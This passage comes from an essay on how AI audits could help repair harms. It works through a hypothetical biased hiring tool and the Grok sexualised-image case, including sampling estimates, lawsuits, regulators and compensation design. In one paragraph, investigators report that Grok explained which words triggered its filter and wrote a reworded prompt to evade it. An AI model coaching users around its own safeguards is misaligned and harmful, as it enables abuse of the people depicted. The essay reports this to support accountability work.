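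Liability gives an operator a more direct reason to stop early. A list of the 600 applicants is also a list of people who could sue, and their lawyers could demand it before trial, so a cautious employer may prefer an audit that reports only a ratio. It is hard to say how often this happens, since companies don't usually explain why they didn't commission an audit.

Auditors may also avoid repair work to protect their independence. Cathy O'Neil worries about auditors who profit from repairs, which is a good reason for an auditor not to run a compensation scheme. But auditors could still identify the people affected with little risk to their independence, just as an accountant can list the customers a bank overcharged and leave the refunds to someone else.

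### Is repair the auditor's job?

One defence of the present arrangement is that prevention protects more people than repair. If the tool causes 600 people to miss out on an interview every year and the employer would have kept it for five more years, correcting it spares 3,000 people, while tracing last year's applicants helps 600 at most. An auditor with limited time may therefore do more good by testing the next product.

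Prevention and repair don't have to compete for the same money, because the operator pays the compensation and writing to 7,600 people takes little of a tester's time. Repair also encourages prevention, since an employer that has to pay for every month a fault lasted has a reason to look for faults early.

Another partial defence is that courts and regulators already exist to repair harm and have powers that auditors lack. Xiao and colleagues found punishment in 114 incidents, and regulators or other public bodies were behind it in 101 of them. Lawsuits brought by regulators were also far more likely to have concrete results than private ones. But courts can act only when someone brings a case. People who had used the AI system that harmed them brought legal action in 84 incidents, while people harmed by a system they hadn't used did so in 27. Two or more kinds of organisation or person took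 part in the same response in only 29% of incidents, so evidence from one often may not reach another.

The remaining possibility is that testers supply evidence and lawyers use it. This happened after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent. The case also helps test the explanations above, because the images came from real use and many showed identifiable people.

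### What happened after the Grok images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, which also answers posts on his social network, X. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. According to a later complaint by Virginia, Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025. People on X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

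Because the images were public, outsiders could measure the problem without sending any prompts. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued as Grok AI Allegedly Generated Over 20,000 Sexualised* describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated its scale. Grok's account made 4,621,335 posts with images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 and found 101 photorealistic sexualised images that appeared to show children. That is about 0.5%, which gives an estimate of 23,338 such images across all the posts. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The CCDH could not establish whether the images were illegal or whether the people in them had consented.

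#### Correction

Grok's developer acted within weeks, but its changes were ineffective. In January it limited image tools to paying subscribers, then announced that it had blocked images of people in revealing clothing where such images were illegal. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when told that the person had not consented, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*.

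Investigators for Virginia later tested Grok from their own account and found that it sometimes refused an instruction, then followed a reworded version of it. When they asked why it had blocked a request, it listed the words that had triggered the filter and wrote a new prompt to get around it. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that by October, further limits on the separate Grok service prevented users in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content.

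#### Punishment and reform

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January and had finished gathering evidence by October, but had not decided whether X had broken the law (Ofcom, 2026). If it thinks X did, it must issue a provisional view and give X a chance to respond before making a final decision. The European Commission's inquiry was also still open in early December. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three yearly reports on the risks of its services mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

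Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (IBTimes UK) reports that both want court orders to stop the practices, and that Virginia also wants the companies to give up their gains and pay a penalty for each wilful violation. Tom's Guide adds that the states are seeking damages, but doesn't specify who would receive them.

Laws have changed faster. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect the week Vergnolle wrote. She doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators haven't enforced the old ones. In September a federal judge refused to block a Minnesota law that penalises generating such images, according to The News International's *Musk's xAI loses court bid to block Minnesota’s strict Deepfake pornography ban*. These measures may protect people who have not yet been depicted in this way.

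#### What the people depicted obtained

Of the 101 images that the CCDH had identified as appearing to show children, 29 were still in public posts on 15 January. Others remained available at separate web addresses after the posts were gone.

For anything more, the people depicted had to sue. A group of women did so in California. In July a judge let them keep their names secret because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In September the court declined to pause their case or move it to Texas (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Three teenagers in Tennessee also sued, and others have joined them.

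A survivor of child sexual abuse, whose pictures had circulated for nearly two decades, alleges that Grok used them to make new ones. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued For Using Child Survivor Photos* reports that she is seeking at least $150,000 for each violation under a U.S. law for victims of such crimes, and the destruction of any illegal material xAI holds.

Reports of these cases up to early December 2026 mention no payment to anyone depicted, though a private settlement might never become public. The women in California had won the right to continue without giving their names. These are poor results after nearly a year, but they don't yet prove that the courts have failed. The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup also took more than a year from lawsuit to settlement, and its facts were much simpler.

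#### Why identifiable victims were not enough

Much of the delay comes from a dispute over who is responsible. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of generating child sexual abuse material, the first such case against a user. X says that people who made such material deliberately broke its terms of service. xAI later sued a photographer in Arkansas, who denies more than 100 criminal charges. Vesti.bg's *xAI на Мъск съди потребители заради дийпфейкове, генерирани с Grok* reports that the company wants him to cover its costs of defending the cases his alleged victims have brought against it.

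xAI has also sued the commentator Ashley St. Clair, who says Grok generated sexually explicit images of her. In the suit, filed in Texas, xAI argues that its terms did not allow her to bring her own case in New York. In October a judge refused to dismiss xAI's suit (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). In a case brought by the British MP Jess Asato, the company argues that obviously fictitious images can't breach anyone's privacy.

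Users did type the requests, and some may have committed crimes. The company says it sent almost 74,000 reports of suspected abuse material to the U.S. clearing house for such reports in 2026, and that they led to more than 240 arrests. But a person depicted has to wait while the company and its users dispute who should pay. The same could happen with the hiring tool, where the employer could blame the vendor, and the vendor could blame the developer of the underlying model.

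Evidence from testing did reach the courts. Both states and the abuse survivor cite the CCDH's estimate in their complaints, and Virginia also relies on its own test account. Like the evidence in the hiring example, this evidence is about a group, so it supports the claim that the safeguards were weak but can't show that any particular person was depicted. To show that she was, the survivor needed the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which identified generated material depicting her.

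### When companies did pay

In some of the 65 incidents with compensation, payment was easier because the harm could be linked to specific people. General Information Services and a subsidiary, which sold background checks, provided $10.5 million in relief to customers affected by inaccurate ones, without a court ruling. Each background check names its subject, so the company's files already connected each error to a person. In Milan, a court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation. He was the only person harmed, and he could prove the harm by showing the suggestions.

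In both cases, as with iTutorGroup, the company's own system produced the error, so the company had no user to blame. With Grok, the company could blame the users who typed the requests. These are only a few cases, and choosing cases in which companies paid can't prove what made them pay. But the comparisons suggest that a clear record of the harm and an undisputed source for it both make payment more likely.

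### What an audit would add to support repair

Auditors can't decide who is responsible for a harm, but they can produce the record needed to decide that. They would have to plan for this from the start, because most of the steps that follow are impossible once the operator has deleted its files.

#### Preserving records and choosing a period

For the employer with 10,000 applicants from group B, the audit would begin with an instruction to stop deleting records. The employer would keep every application, the tool's answer and score, the applicant's contact details, the date and the tool's version. It should also keep a working copy of the old version, or ask the vendor to. Privacy law may limit how long the employer can hold these records, so the parties could agree to have an outside custodian keep them and destroy them when the repair is finished.

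The auditor then works out when the fault began. If the gap between groups first appears in decisions made in March, after the vendor updated the model, people rejected in February need no letter. The *look-back period* should start when the fault began, not when the auditor arrived. If the employer has lost the records for some months, somebody has to decide what to assume about the people rejected then. Treating them all as possibly affected would at least stop the employer from benefiting from the loss.

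#### Finding the people and telling them

Next the auditor runs the rejected applications through the old and the corrected versions of the tool. If the answers are partly random, the auditor has to run each application several times. Suppose the old version selects an applicant in 4 of 20 runs and the corrected version selects her in 16. The fault lowered her chance of an interview by about 60 percentage points. The test detects no loss for an applicant whom both versions reject every time. The result depends on how well the fault was corrected, so the retest from the previous section has to come first.

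The employer should write to all 7,600 applicants, not just those the auditor identified, because the test will miss some people. The letter should say that the employer used software in the decision, what was wrong with the software, what the test found for that applicant and how to ask for a review. It should not require anyone to prove the fault again or give up the right to sue.

Notifying the people harmed is harder with images. If someone altered a photograph that a person had posted on X, the company could write to the account's owner. If the photograph came from elsewhere, finding the person would mean matching faces to names, which is itself an intrusion. A confidential service that lets people ask about their own photographs would be safer, but it would reach only those who thought to ask.

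#### A new decision and compensation

Often the best way to repair a wrong decision is to make it again correctly. In hiring, a person who can't see the old score could review each application, and the employer could offer an interview for the next suitable vacancy. As the iTutorGroup settlement showed, this helps little if the company has stopped hiring. For images, the equivalent is to remove the image from every web address, including any that still work after the post is gone.

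Compensation covers what a new decision can't restore. Suppose the parties value a lost interview at $1,000, or $600,000 for the 600 people. If nobody can tell who they were, splitting the money among all 7,600 gives each about $79. Most of it then goes to people who lost nothing, and those who did lose an interview recover only a small part of their loss. If the employer's records identify the 600, each gets the full $1,000 at the same total cost to the employer. For partly random tools, the payment could be proportional to the lost chance of an interview, so the applicant whose chance fell by 60 percentage points would receive $600.

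Compensation cannot fully repair some harms. Money can help the family of a patient who died after a missed diagnosis, but it doesn't undo the loss. Nobody can guarantee that every copy of a harmful image has been deleted. For people harmed in these ways, an honest account of what happened may matter as much as the payment.

#### A say for the people affected

In the incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied, companies and lawyers usually decided whether to pay, how much and to whom. Almost none of the incidents showed any consultation with the people harmed. An employer could ask a sample of the rejected applicants what they want before it sets the terms. Some may want money, others may want a fresh review, and others may care most that the company stops using the tool. They may also describe a harm that the auditor didn't measure, such as giving up on applying for similar jobs. People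 who fear exposure, like the women in California, need a way to take part without making their names public.

O'Neil's concern about incentives still applies, so the auditor should only identify the people harmed and document the method, for a fee that doesn't rise with the number found. The operator would pay, and a court, a regulator or an independent administrator would approve the terms.

#### The risk of discouraging audits

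A serious objection to a duty to pay is that companies may avoid audits that could lead to a large bill. Employers in New York could already decide that the hiring law didn't cover them, and this duty would make that choice more tempting.

One answer is to make a company owe the people harmed the same whether or not it looked for the fault. Regulators could then reduce penalties for companies that find a fault themselves and compensate people without a lawsuit. This would work only if companies that never look run a real risk that someone else will find the fault, and outside testers create part of that risk.

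Outside testers can also protect the evidence. When they report a fault to the employer, they can ask it to keep its records, and they can tell a regulator or a lawyer for possible claimants at the same time. If the employer deletes its logs after 30 days and the tester waits the usual 90 days before telling anyone else, the logs of every decision made before the report will be gone by publication.
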